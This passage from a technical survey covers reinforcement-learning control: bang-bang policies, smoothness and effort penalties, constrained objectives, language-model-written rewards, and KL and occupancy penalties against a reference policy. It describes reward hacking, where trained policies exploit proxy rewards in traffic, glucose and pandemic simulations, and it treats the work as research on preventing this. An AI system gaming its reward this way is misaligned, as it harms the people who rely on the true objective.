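*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, when the dynamics are linear in the action, fast switching between extremes can follow any path that intermediate commands produce, with an error that vanishes as the time step shrinks. The switching only has to match the average command. For example, a controller can imitate a steady 0.4 by outputting +1 on 70% of the steps and −1 on the other 30%. A faster loop therefore reduces the reward lost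 to chattering but increases the strain on the motor.

The case for using only extreme commands is weaker when the time step is fixed. Feng and colleagues point out that reaching a target without overshooting often takes intermediate commands, and that bang-bang control is not generally optimal for nonlinear systems. In their worst case, the safe region is so narrow that a single full-strength command takes the system out of it.

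### Policies that can choose only the extremes

Seyde and colleagues removed the intermediate actions to test how much the theory explains in practice. They replaced the usual Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin toss between the minimum and maximum of each action component. A robot with six joints then has 2⁶ = 64 possible commands at each step.

They made this change in four algorithms, PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2. MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation) uses Q-estimates to construct an improved policy and then fits the network to it. DreamerV2 learns a model of the environment from camera images and trains the policy on simulated experience from that model. The eight tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of physics simulations, and included a running cheetah, a walking dog and a pole that a moving cart must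 swing upright. Only the walking humanoid and one of the two cart-pole tasks had an action cost.

The two-valued policies performed about as well as the Gaussian ones on most tasks, over four runs each. On the cart-pole task with a penalty on actions, the two-valued controller swung the pole up and balanced it, but it kept incurring the penalty for full-strength commands, while the Gaussian controller could use small ones. Two-valued SAC did worse on both cart-pole tasks, which the researchers attribute to the policy settling too early. Two-valued DreamerV2 did poorly at spinning an object with a finger, a task that was also difficult for its Gaussian version.

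The trained Gaussian policies often behaved like bang-bang controllers anyway. Seyde and colleagues sorted the actions MPO policies took over 1,000 steps into eleven bins and found them concentrated at the extremes for the finger, the two-legged walker and the four-legged runner. On the cart-pole task with an action cost, the policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and near-zero actions to balance it, as the theory predicts. For the humanoid, the pattern varied between joints and training runs.

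A two-valued policy might match a Gaussian policy's score without being as good a controller. Full-strength commands carry an untrained agent further, so the two-valued policy may find rewards sooner and make up for a cruder final controller. Seyde and colleagues therefore trained two new policies, one Gaussian and one two-valued, to copy a trained Gaussian policy, so that neither had to discover rewards for itself. For the two-valued policy, they first rounded the trained policy's actions to the extremes. The two new policies learned about equally well on every task except the humanoid.

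Seyde and colleagues take this as further evidence that the teachers were using bang-bang control. The result is also consistent with a weaker claim, that rounding the teachers' commands did little harm in these simulations. The action counts support the stronger claim for the finger, the walker and the four-legged runner, where the teachers' commands were already near the limits.

The pendulum swing-up task has only two state dimensions, so the researchers could check learned policies against the best action for each state. They computed these actions by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values stop changing. With no action penalty, the best policy was bang-bang. The learned Gaussian and two-valued policies both came close to it, and the two-valued policy got there faster. With a quadratic penalty, the two-valued policy could not represent the best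 solution and earned less reward. With an absolute-value penalty, the best policy was bang-off-bang, but a Gaussian policy learned faster than one limited to −1, 0 and +1, which often chose zero and so explored slowly. The form of the best controller therefore doesn't reliably predict which policy will learn best.

### Why switching does little harm in simulation

Seyde and colleagues found two-valued policies about as robust as Gaussian ones, although control engineers would expect a switching controller to be fragile because a late or noisy measurement makes it switch at the wrong moment. They trained both kinds of policy on robots with altered mass, body shape, friction or damping. They also trained policies under ideal conditions, then tested them with sensors that froze, dropped out or returned noisy values, with readings six steps late, and with control rates cut to between a tenth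 and a quarter of the original.

They suggest that the robot's body acts as a low-pass filter, letting slow changes through and suppressing fast ones, an explanation similar to Shamass's argument about a car's inertia. When an alternating force acts on a free mass, the movement shrinks with the square of the frequency, so a force at 50 Hz moves the mass only 1/2,500 as far as an equally strong force at 1 Hz.

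On a real machine, the motor, gears and battery come before this filter and take the full load of every reversal, as the Boston drone's high current draw showed. The robustness tests varied the sensors, timing and body, but not heating or wear, so they cannot show that switching is safe for hardware. Seyde and colleagues make the same distinction between benchmarks and robots, whose energy and maintenance costs affect the choice of controller. The action penalties they tried reduced the switching but could hinder exploration. They conclude that return alone is not enough to compare algorithms meant for real machines.

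### Whether the reward or the learner picks the extremes

Another possible weakness of the comparison with Gaussian policies is that discrete policies may be easier to train. *RN-D* (Bian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the Gaussian in PPO with a choice among 41 evenly spaced values per action component and got better results on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. A Gaussian policy's gradient estimates become noisier as the policy becomes more certain and its bell curve narrows. In a simplified one-step case, halving the curve's width quadruples the variance of these estimates, whereas the variance of a discrete policy's estimates stays bounded.

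Bian and colleagues then kept the 41 outputs but used the average of the outputs as the mean of a Gaussian, and trained that instead. Most of the improvement disappeared, so they attribute the improvement to the training loss rather than the discrete actions themselves. The training loss may also explain some of the success of two-valued policies. The scores of those policies still show that extreme commands are enough for many benchmark tasks, but not that extreme commands earn more reward than moderate ones.

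Discrete actions also do well outside reinforcement learning. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) reports that robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations did as well or better when they predicted discrete actions, even on tasks that need high precision. These policies could choose from more than two values, so the finding supports coarse commands in general more than it supports switching between extremes.

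Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, tested two-valued policies again on eight Control Suite tasks, alongside a Q-learning method with up to nine values per component. Two-valued MPO scored highest on both walker tasks, with 738 against 713 for running. The nine-value method won on four others, including the running cheetah (788 to 648), and the best methods nearly tied on the remaining two. We cannot tell from these scores whether intermediate actions help, because the methods differ in much more than their action values and the study includes no Gaussian policy. The learning algorithm clearly matters, though, since two-valued PPO scored only 258 on the running walker with the same commands available as two-valued MPO.

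A learner can also do well without adopting the bang-bang solution. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026), SAC controlled a cart much like the one at the start of this section, with a reward of −1 per step and potential-based shaping. SAC needed an average of 31.6 steps to reach the target, compared with 30.3 for the best controller, but it used at least 90% of full thrust on only 32% of its steps. Under this reward, softer commands reduce the return so little that training does little to remove them.

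Shamass had suspected that SAC was failing to reach the extremes because it passes its output through a tanh curve. The curve flattens near the limits, which weakens the learning signal there, to 19% of its full strength at an action of 0.9. He added a term that restored the signal. The cart then used at least 90% of thrust on 99% of its steps, but it reached the target from only 2% of the starting points because the controller had not learned when to reverse.

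Learners trained on the same task can differ greatly in how often they use extreme commands. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the fraction of action components above 95% of the limit for two methods that train robots to reach goals. In a maze with a simulated humanoid, the fraction was 0.7% for the direction-conditioned method and 92.3% for the comparison method, over three runs each. In the hardest maze for a four-legged robot, the direction-conditioned method had the higher fraction, 60.7% against 35.5%. The task alone can't easily explain differences this large, so extreme commands in a trained policy are not enough to show that they are optimal for its reward.

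## Redesigning the reward: penalties and constraints

When a reward encourages rough commands or does not discourage them, the designer can add a penalty for roughness. The penalty is meant to change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping cannot do. The designer has to choose how to measure roughness and how heavily to weight the penalty against the task, and can get either choice wrong.

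### What each cost measures

Effort penalties depend on the action at a single moment. The most common is the sum of the squared components of the action, ‖a‖². A torque penalty applies the same formula to the motor torques, and an energy penalty sums the absolute value of torque times joint velocity over all joints. A motor that holds a leg still against gravity does no mechanical work, so it incurs the torque penalty but not the energy penalty, even though it heats up.

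Smoothness costs compare consecutive actions. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three of them:

First difference: ‖a(t) − a(t−1)‖²

Second difference: ‖a(t) − 2a(t−1) + a(t−2)‖²

Third difference: ‖a(t) − 3a(t−1) + 3a(t−2) − a(t−3)‖²

The first is the action-rate penalty. The second penalises the command's acceleration and the third its jerk. For a single motor, the costs per step are:

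| Command | Size | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising by 0.1 per step | varies | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipping between +1 and −1 at every step | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

An effort penalty is the same for a steady full-strength command as for one that flips at every step, so it reduces oscillation only by making the commands smaller. The three smoothness penalties are zero for the steady command but not for the flipping one. A single jump from −1 to +1 adds a total of 4, 8 or 24 under the three penalties, while flipping at every step at 50 Hz adds 200, 800 or 3,200 each second. A moderate weight can therefore remove the flipping and still allow useful bang-bang control, such as the single reversal that brings a cart to its target fastest.

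The order of the difference determines which frequencies the penalty suppresses most. Each differencing multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave of frequency f by 2 sin(πf / f_s), where f_s is the control rate. This factor is 1 at a sixth of the control rate, so at equal weights a higher-order penalty is larger above that frequency and smaller below it.

Ahmed and colleagues gave all three penalties a weight of 0.1 to make the comparison direct. But with equal weights, the third-difference penalty is 16 times as large as the first-difference one for a command that flips at every step, as the table of penalties shows. They trained PPO five times on each of four simulated tasks and measured roughness by the standard deviation of the action's jerk, which is close to what the third-difference penalty minimises. Each cell below gives the return and then the jerk.

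| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,052 / 6.81 | 1,977 / 8.01 | −6 / 0.158 | 204 / 2.52 |
| First difference | 990 / 2.81 | 1,711 / 2.57 | −4 / 0.144 | 102 / 2.22 |
| Second difference | 937 / 1.73 | 1,577 / 2.83 | −5 / 0.143 | 185 / 1.50 |
| Third difference | 725 / 1.44 | 1,379 / 1.82 | −5 / 0.097 | 230 / 1.05 |

The paper concludes that the jerk penalty offers the best trade-off. It gave the smoothest commands on every task, and on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, it also had the highest average return. The case for it is weaker on HalfCheetah, a running robot, where it reduced jerk by 79% but also reduced return by 31%. The ordinary action-rate penalty reduced jerk there by 59% and return by only 6%. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, returns varied so much between runs that the apparent losses may be due to chance.

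### Squares, absolute values, logarithms and bounded costs

A designer can also adjust how steeply the penalty rises with the size of each change in the command. The table compares moving a command by 1 all at once with moving it in ten equal steps. The bounded penalty is 1 − exp(−4d) for a change of size d, and the logarithmic penalty is ln(1 + d).

| Form of cost | One change of 1 | Ten changes of 0.1 |
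|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0.10 |
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Bounded | 0.98 | 3.30 |

A squared penalty strongly favours spreading a change over many steps. It also barely penalises small jitter, since the penalty for a flip of 0.02 is only a ten-thousandth of that for a flip of 2. An absolute-value penalty depends only on the total distance the command travels. Logarithmic and bounded penalties favour one large change over many small ones, which suits equipment that wears a little each time it switches, such as a compressor. The squared penalty is better suited to a machine that is harmed most by sudden jolts.

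Smoothness penalties suit building control because rooms warm and cool slowly, while fans and valves wear with use. Ahmed and colleagues simulated a two-zone building with dynamics fitted to real data, and their penalties cut equipment switching by 60%. They expect this to save energy because earlier studies link frequent switching to higher consumption, but they give no measured saving.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, measured energy use in a simulated seven-zone office whose fans have four settings from off to high. They tried a logarithmic and an absolute-value penalty on ten controllers, with three runs of each. Under the absolute-value penalty, PPO's action fluctuation fell from 9.75 to 4.04, but its energy use rose from 154.8 to 159.7 kilowatt-hours. All nine comparison controllers used more energy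 with this penalty, and eight of them left more occupants dissatisfied, according to a standard comfort estimate. Some of these differences are within the spread between runs, but the consistent rise in energy use counts against the idea that smoother control saves energy by itself.

The tenth controller was Yang and colleagues' own. It predicts how the rooms would warm or cool if every fan kept its current setting, and evaluates each possible change against that forecast. Its fluctuation fell by 69%, with almost no change in energy use or comfort. How much a smoothness penalty worsens energy use or comfort evidently depends on how well the controller can predict the building's slow response.

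They had proposed the logarithm so that the penalty would not swamp the rest of the reward during early random exploration. The absolute value gave lower fluctuation in nearly every case, which the scoring helps to explain. With their weights, the penalty for a change of three fan settings is 9 under the absolute value and 6.9 under the logarithm, while the penalties for a change of one setting are 3 and 3.5. Their fluctuation score squares each change, so it counts a three-setting jump nine times as heavily as a single step, whereas a score that counted switches might have favoured the logarithm.

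### Why the policy needs to observe the previous action

An action-rate penalty makes the reward depend on the previous action as well as the current state, so a policy that cannot observe the previous action lacks information it needs to choose well. Suppose that in some state the task reward is −(a − 0.5)² and the penalty is (a − a_prev)². For this step alone, the best action is halfway between 0.5 and the previous action. It is 0.5 if the previous action was 0.5, and 0 if the previous action was −0.5. If both cases are equally common and the policy cannot distinguish them, its best output is 0.25, which is optimal in neither case. A critic that cannot observe the previous action also predicts returns less accurately, because identical observations lead to different returns.

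The remedy is to add every past action that the penalty uses to the observation. Ahmed and colleagues added the last three actions, and Seyde and colleagues added one when they tested a penalty on action changes.

### Why a weight fails at a new control rate

If a smoothness penalty uses the squared difference between successive commands, a weight tuned at one control rate has a different effect at another. Let Δt be the time step in seconds. A smooth command with slope a′ changes by about a′Δt per step, so its penalty before weighting is about a′²Δt² per step, or a′²Δt per second. Halving the time step halves the penalty per second. A command that flips between +1 and −1 at every step incurs a penalty of 4 per step, or 4/Δt per second, so halving the time step doubles the penalty per second.

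| Control rate | Cost per second of a 1 Hz sine wave | Cost per second of flipping at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 0.39 | 200 |
| 100 Hz | 0.20 | 400 |
| 500 Hz | 0.04 | 2,000 |

If the learner also collects task reward at every step, the total task reward also doubles when the control rate doubles. Relative to the task reward, the penalty on flipping stays the same and the penalty on smooth motion falls to a quarter. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) multiply the whole reward by Δt, so each weight is a rate per second. This keeps the task reward per second constant, but under a squared penalty, the penalty on smooth motion would still fall to a quarter. Dividing each difference by Δt before squaring restores the penalty on smooth motion but quadruples the penalty on flipping. No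 rescaling preserves both, because flipping at every step is a 25 Hz oscillation in a 50 Hz loop and a 50 Hz oscillation in a 100 Hz loop.

Penalties on higher-order differences are more sensitive to the time step. When the time step halves, the summed penalty on a smooth command falls by a factor of 8 for squared second differences and 32 for squared third differences. The sum of absolute first differences doesn't change.

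According to *ACERAC* (2021), standard simulated benchmarks run at 20 to 60 Hz and real robots at 200 to 500 Hz or more. When the control frequency increases from 50 to 500 Hz, the penalty for flipping rises a hundredfold relative to the penalty for smooth motion.

At a single control rate, a smoothness weight can transfer well between robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for seven legged robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Their smoothness cost adds the squared first and second differences of the joint targets, and a weight of 0.06 worked for all seven. Unlike the joint targets, torques differed in scale from robot to robot, and the torque weight varied thirtyfold even after a correction for mass.

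Some designers leave smoothness out of the reward and limit the command directly. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) uses a reward that penalises a simulated drone's tracking error and control effort, then passes the policy's output through a smoothing filter and a rate limiter.

### When a cost stops the learner from exploring

An effort penalty can keep an untrained controller from moving, just as a large crash penalty can keep an untrained driving controller parked. Suppose random movement reaches a goal with a reward of 100 once in 1,000 episodes, and moving incurs an effort penalty of 1 per episode. Exploring then gives an average return of −0.9 per episode and standing still gives 0, although a trained controller would get about 99.

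Seyde and colleagues found that an action cost can stop a policy from learning a task when rewards are sparse. On tasks where a robot had to swing up a pole, walk or run, a Gaussian policy and a policy limited to −1, 0 and +1 both learned to avoid the cost and ended with zero return. A policy limited to −1 and +1 solved the tasks. It kept exploring because it could not save effort by choosing a smaller action.

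Penalties can also lower performance when rewards are frequent. Seyde and colleagues penalised the squared action, the change in action, or both for a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner. The commands became smaller and smoother, but the gaits became only slightly more robust to disturbances such as faulty or late sensor readings, and the runner scored lower under the original reward. The lower score is not necessarily a loss, since the original reward did not include smoothness.

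Like crash penalties, the action cost can be phased in. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) trains a controller in stages, first to reach the target in minimum time, then to use as little action as possible. The study reports that the second problem could be solved only after the first. With the action cost at a tenth of its proper weight, total action did not fall, so a staged schedule still needs tuning. *SoloParkour* (2024) similarly tightens limits on a four-legged robot's movement during training, so that the robot can first discover agile ways to move.

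Phasing in a penalty changes the order in which a controller learns, but not the final reward. It can keep the penalty from suppressing exploration early in training, but it doesn't fix a final penalty that is too heavy for the task.

### A floor under the task reward

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, avoid choosing a penalty weight. The usual objective is to maximise task reward minus α times the control cost, and the designer has to guess α. They ask the designer for a minimum acceptable task reward r̄ per step, and the learner then minimises cost subject to that floor:

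minimise E[Q_c(s, a)] subject to E[Q_r(s, a)] ≥ V̄, where V̄ = r̄ / (1 − γ)

Q_r and Q_c are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost. For example, with r̄ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the floor V̄ is 90.

A Lagrange multiplier, a variable that puts a price on breaking a constraint, turns this into a problem that an ordinary learner can handle:

maximise over the policy, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[λ(Q_r(s, a) − V̄) − Q_c(s, a)]

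If the policy earns less than the floor, the bracket is negative and the minimisation raises λ, which gives the task reward more weight. Once the policy exceeds the floor, λ falls and the weight shifts towards reducing cost. Dividing the expression by λ gives Q_r − Q_c/λ plus a constant, which is the usual penalised objective with α = 1/λ. The method therefore searches for the penalty weight during training.

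A very large λ makes training unstable, so Bohez and colleagues divide the whole expression by λ + 1, which makes the weights on task and cost add up to 1. With λ = 9, the task has weight 0.9 and the cost 0.1. They start λ at its maximum, so the cost has almost no influence until the policy can do the task. This phases the cost in without a hand-made schedule. But their benchmark tasks all have rewards that guide the learner, so they did not test the sparse case in which Seyde and colleagues saw exploration fail.

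They compared three versions of MPO on simulated tasks: one with the floor, one with the task reward alone, and one with the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for small commands. Each cell gives the average task reward per step, out of a maximum of 1, and then the control cost, which is the size of the control signal. Both are measured over the second half of the episode.

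| Task | Floor of 0.9 | Task reward only | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.998 / 0.013 | 1.000 / 1.459 | 0.998 / 0.074 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.998 / 4.5 | 0.993 / 37.3 | 0.999 / 27.0 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.903 / 21.6 | 0.984 / 26.8 | 0.990 / 29.4 |

On cart-pole, the agent trained without a control cost switched rapidly between large forces in opposite directions while balancing the pole. Minimising the control cost subject to a floor on the reward cut that cost by more than 99% and the reward by 0.2%, so the switching had almost no effect on the task reward. Bohez and colleagues note that using the policy's mean action instead of a random sample would have smoothed the behaviour somewhat, so some of the roughness came from exploration noise.

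In the walking task, the humanoid slowed down until its reward was only just above the floor, because walking more slowly incurs a smaller penalty. A designer who sets the floor lower than necessary will therefore get a sluggish controller. If the controller cannot reach the floor, λ stays near its maximum and the penalty has little effect.

The next test used a detailed simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with direct-drive motors, on rough ground. The robot was rewarded for forward speed and penalised mainly for motor power. Fixed penalties failed when the reward kept rising with speed. Depending on the weight, the robot either stood still or ran the whole course at about 1.25 metres per second. Capping the reward at the target speed helped. With a target of 0.3 metres per second, the best fixed weight overshot by 0.06 and used 155 watts on average, while the floor overshot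 by 0.04 and used 90 watts. At a target of 0.1, however, one fixed weight matched the floor's accuracy and used less power, 104 watts against 127.

A robot can meet a minimum average speed by alternating between running and standing. Bohez and colleagues therefore trained a network to output a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, which pushes the robot to maintain the speed throughout. During training, the robot swung between too slow and too fast with a single multiplier, but followed the target more closely with the state-dependent one. They also trained one policy to accept any target up to 0.5 metres per second. It stayed close to its targets but used 361 watts at the top speed, compared with 143 watts for a policy trained only for that speed.

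Finally, they trained a real Sawyer robot arm to move a cube to a target while keeping it in a camera's view at least 95% of the time. The arm learned first to keep the cube visible, then to reach the target, and it found paths around the obstacles. The experiment shows that the method runs on hardware, but it gives no evidence about oscillation on a real machine because it constrained visibility and penalised distance from the target.

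### Limits in physical units

Later work on legged robots mostly returns to maximising a reward, subject to limits on the robot's behaviour. Kim and colleagues use three reward terms, for following the commanded speed, low torque and smooth actions. They add eleven constraints on things such as joint angles, torques, foot clearance and step timing. An engineer who wants the feet to rise at least 7 centimetres can enter that number directly, and the robot's description file supplies the motor limits.

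Their algorithm enforces each limit with a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls steeply as the policy approaches the limit and is nearly flat well inside it. An untrained policy violates many of the limits, and the barrier is undefined outside them. The algorithm therefore relaxes each limit to just beyond the policy's current performance and tightens it as the policy improves.

To test whether this saves tuning, Kim and colleagues also built a controller with twelve reward terms and no constraints, and tuned it for their robot Raibo. They then applied both training setups to ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much. The constrained version followed commands about as well as before, but the reward-only version did much worse. The comparison covers one pair of robots, and the researchers tuned the baseline themselves, but the cause they identify is general. The size of each reward term changes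 with the robot, which upsets the balance between the terms. Even with the constraints, they kept a smoothness penalty, which they call crucial for preventing motor vibration on real robots.

*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", enforces limits more simply. Each violation creates a probability δ that the learner loses all reward from that moment on, and larger violations make δ larger. The learner then maximises

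E[Σ γᵗ · (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) · rₜ]

With δ = 0.25 at every step, the weight on the reward falls to 32% after four steps. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO needs only a small change to use this objective. Strict constraints can prevent learning here too. When the researchers treated every constraint as absolute, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot breaks some limit almost all the time. To avoid this, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raise the maximum δ for their milder constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 over the first 60% of training.

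They also point out that the method conflicts with ordinary smoothness penalties. Suppose the task reward is 1 and the penalty for a violent movement is 3, for a total of −2. If the movement also breaks a torque limit and δ is 0.25, the learner receives 0.75 × (−2) = −1.5, so breaking the limit improves its reward. Violent movements tend to incur the penalty and break the limit together, so the effect is strongest for the movements the penalty is meant to discourage.

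They make every reward term positive, so losing reward can never be an advantage. For each joint, the robot receives exp(−d/σ), where d is the change in that joint's command and σ sets the scale. A steady command receives 1, and a very large change receives almost nothing. This bounded form gives little incentive to improve very rough commands. With σ = 0.25, reducing a change from 2 to 1.5 raises the reward by only 0.002. SoloParkour uses a cruder method to keep its rewards from going negative. It adds 0.5 at every step and replaces any total below zero with zero, so all sufficiently bad steps receive the same reward.

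### Rewards written by language models

When a language model writes the reward, whether it includes a smoothness cost depends largely on how the search scores the trained policies. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a task description, and wrote 16 reward functions at a time. The system trained a policy on each with PPO, scored the policies on the task, and returned the best reward to GPT-4 with training statistics for revision. With five searches of five rounds each, the resulting rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

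This selection keeps a smoothness penalty only if it raises the task score. Ma and colleagues give an example reward for a robot hand turning an object that penalises fast spinning of the object but includes no penalty on the hand's commands.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors, so the search favours rewards without safety terms, which is a problem for real robots. They therefore instruct the language model to include terms for stability and smoothness in every reward it writes. They tested controllers on a real Go1, a small four-legged robot, with a target speed of 2 metres per second. The controller from the original Eureka did not walk, while the best one from DrEureka reached 1.83 metres per second, against 1.32 for a human-designed set-up.

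Unlike Eureka, the new method also varied the simulator's physics during training. But when the researchers used the new reward without that variation, the robot still walked at 1.21 metres per second. The reward therefore accounts for much of the improvement, although the safety instruction covered more than smoothness and the two searches' rewards also differed in other ways.

Task scores still guide more recent systems. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reruns a Eureka-style search as a baseline, with two rounds of two candidates. GPT-6 Astra revises its rewards using task scores and statistics for each reward term. *RDA* (2026) adds a visual review of the robot's movements, though fast jitter is hard to see. *Text2Touch* (2025), which trains a real robot hand with touch sensors, found that no policy succeeded with a fixed success bonus, so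 the language model also needs to control the scale of that bonus and of the failure penalty.

Some of these searches produce smoothness penalties. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), the reward for a simulated Go1 that has to recover from pushes contains 14 terms, including penalties on torque and on abrupt actions. However, a search that selects rewards by task success alone may leave such penalties too weak to protect the motors. Including motor current or command smoothness in the score would push the search towards stronger penalties.

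## Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

A smoothness penalty cannot correct behaviour that is smooth but wrong, such as the automated car stopping on the ramp in the merging-traffic case. To prevent such behaviour through the reward, the designer would have to anticipate the missing term.

The designer often already has an acceptable controller, such as a model of human driving or a hand-tuned PID loop. Training can use it as a reference policy and penalise the learned policy for straying too far from it. Human drivers almost never park permanently on a ramp, so a policy that stays close to human driving won't either, even if doing so earns more reward. How well this works depends on how the designer measures closeness.

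### Comparing actions

The usual measure compares the actions that the two policies would take in the same state. For a learned policy π and a reference policy π₀, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in state s is

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a | s) · log[ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ], summed over the actions a.

The divergence between the learned policy π and the trusted policy π₀ is zero when both choose every action with the same probability, and large when π often takes actions that π₀ rarely takes. The learner maximises its return minus a weight λ times the average divergence over the states it visits.

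*SPACeR* (2025) applies this penalty to simulated driving, with a model of human drivers as the reference, because rewards for reaching a goal without crashing often lead to unnatural acceleration and overly sharp manoeuvres. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) swap the two policies in the penalty to give D(π₀ ‖ π), which mainly penalises the learner for abandoning actions that people often take.

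The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters for rough control. Suppose human drivers brake hard on 0.1% of steps and the learned policy does so on 10%. KL(policy ‖ human) is then 0.37 and KL(human ‖ policy) is 0.10, so the first is the stronger penalty on sharp manoeuvres that people seldom make.

### Comparing what the policies visit

A small difference in action probabilities can lead to a large difference in outcomes. Suppose a car starts out driving and may stop for good at each step. The reference policy stops with probability 0.001 per step and the learned policy with probability 0.01, a difference of less than one percentage point. But at γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time the car spends parked rises from 9% to 50%.

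The average KL divergence between the action distributions is 0.007. The divergence between the distributions of visited states is 0.55, about 78 times as large. The designer could compensate by making λ 78 times larger, but that would also penalise harmless changes of action 78 times as heavily.

The alternative is to penalise differences in the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. A policy's return depends only on its occupancy measure and the reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function of s and a, including the true one that the designer could not write down.

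*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that comparing actions is not enough in general. For any penalty in a broad family based on action distributions, including KL, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference on the penalised proxy reward but does worse on the true reward.

### A bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

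Average speed is a reasonable proxy by this definition, because in ordinary human driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for this proxy, but they measured it over runs of their own trained policies, not over moments of human driving. The correlation seen in human driving can break down once the learner reaches situations that human drivers avoid.

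The bound limits how much damage this can do. Write J for a policy's average discounted reward per step, R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and σ for each reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

where χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_π₀)² / μ_π₀ measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. For example, take r = 0.8 and a policy that raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.25, the penalty term is 0.3, and the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the penalty term is 0.6 and the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

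The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². An increase in the remainder raises the proxy without improving the true reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits that increase to √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward.

The bound holds only if the learned policy never does anything the reference policy has zero probability of doing. It can also be too pessimistic to use. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound is zero or less for every policy.

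### Results on traffic, glucose and the pandemic

The occupancy measure is hard to compute directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the learned policy's data from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio μ_π/μ_π₀, and the algorithm lowers the reward where this ratio is high. If the learned policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference policy, the χ² version subtracts an amount proportional to 100, while a KL penalty on occupancy subtracts an amount proportional to log 100, about 4.6.

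They tested the method in three of Pan and colleagues' environments. The reference policies imitated a model of human driving, a PID controller for insulin, and a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2,280 | −72,600 | −12.3 |
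| Proxy reward alone | −57,380 | −599,000 | −29.6 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −73,400 | −12.2 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1,150 | −47,600 | −11.2 |
| True reward | −930 | −43,400 | −2.7 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that came from optimising the proxy alone. In traffic control, the simpler penalty on actions did almost as well as the penalty on occupancy, but in glucose control it did not improve on the reference policy. The glucose proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

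These results use the best λ for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward cannot choose λ this way, and the choice matters. In the traffic task, reducing λ for the occupancy penalty to a quarter of its best value lowered the true reward to −54,350, nearly as bad as with no penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found another weakness in the occupancy penalty. Policies trained with it still visited some states and actions that the reference never did, because the discriminator received too few updates to detect them. More discriminator training reduced these visits considerably. Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. As expected, it scored better on worst-case reward, which it optimises,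 and it stayed competitive on true reward. They chose r by worst-case reward, which a designer can compute without knowing the true reward.

### Recorded movement as the reference

For a legged robot there may be no trusted policy to imitate, but there are recordings of animals and people walking. An adversarial motion prior uses them to reward natural movement. A discriminator D looks at pairs of consecutive states and learns to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the robot. The robot then receives the style reward

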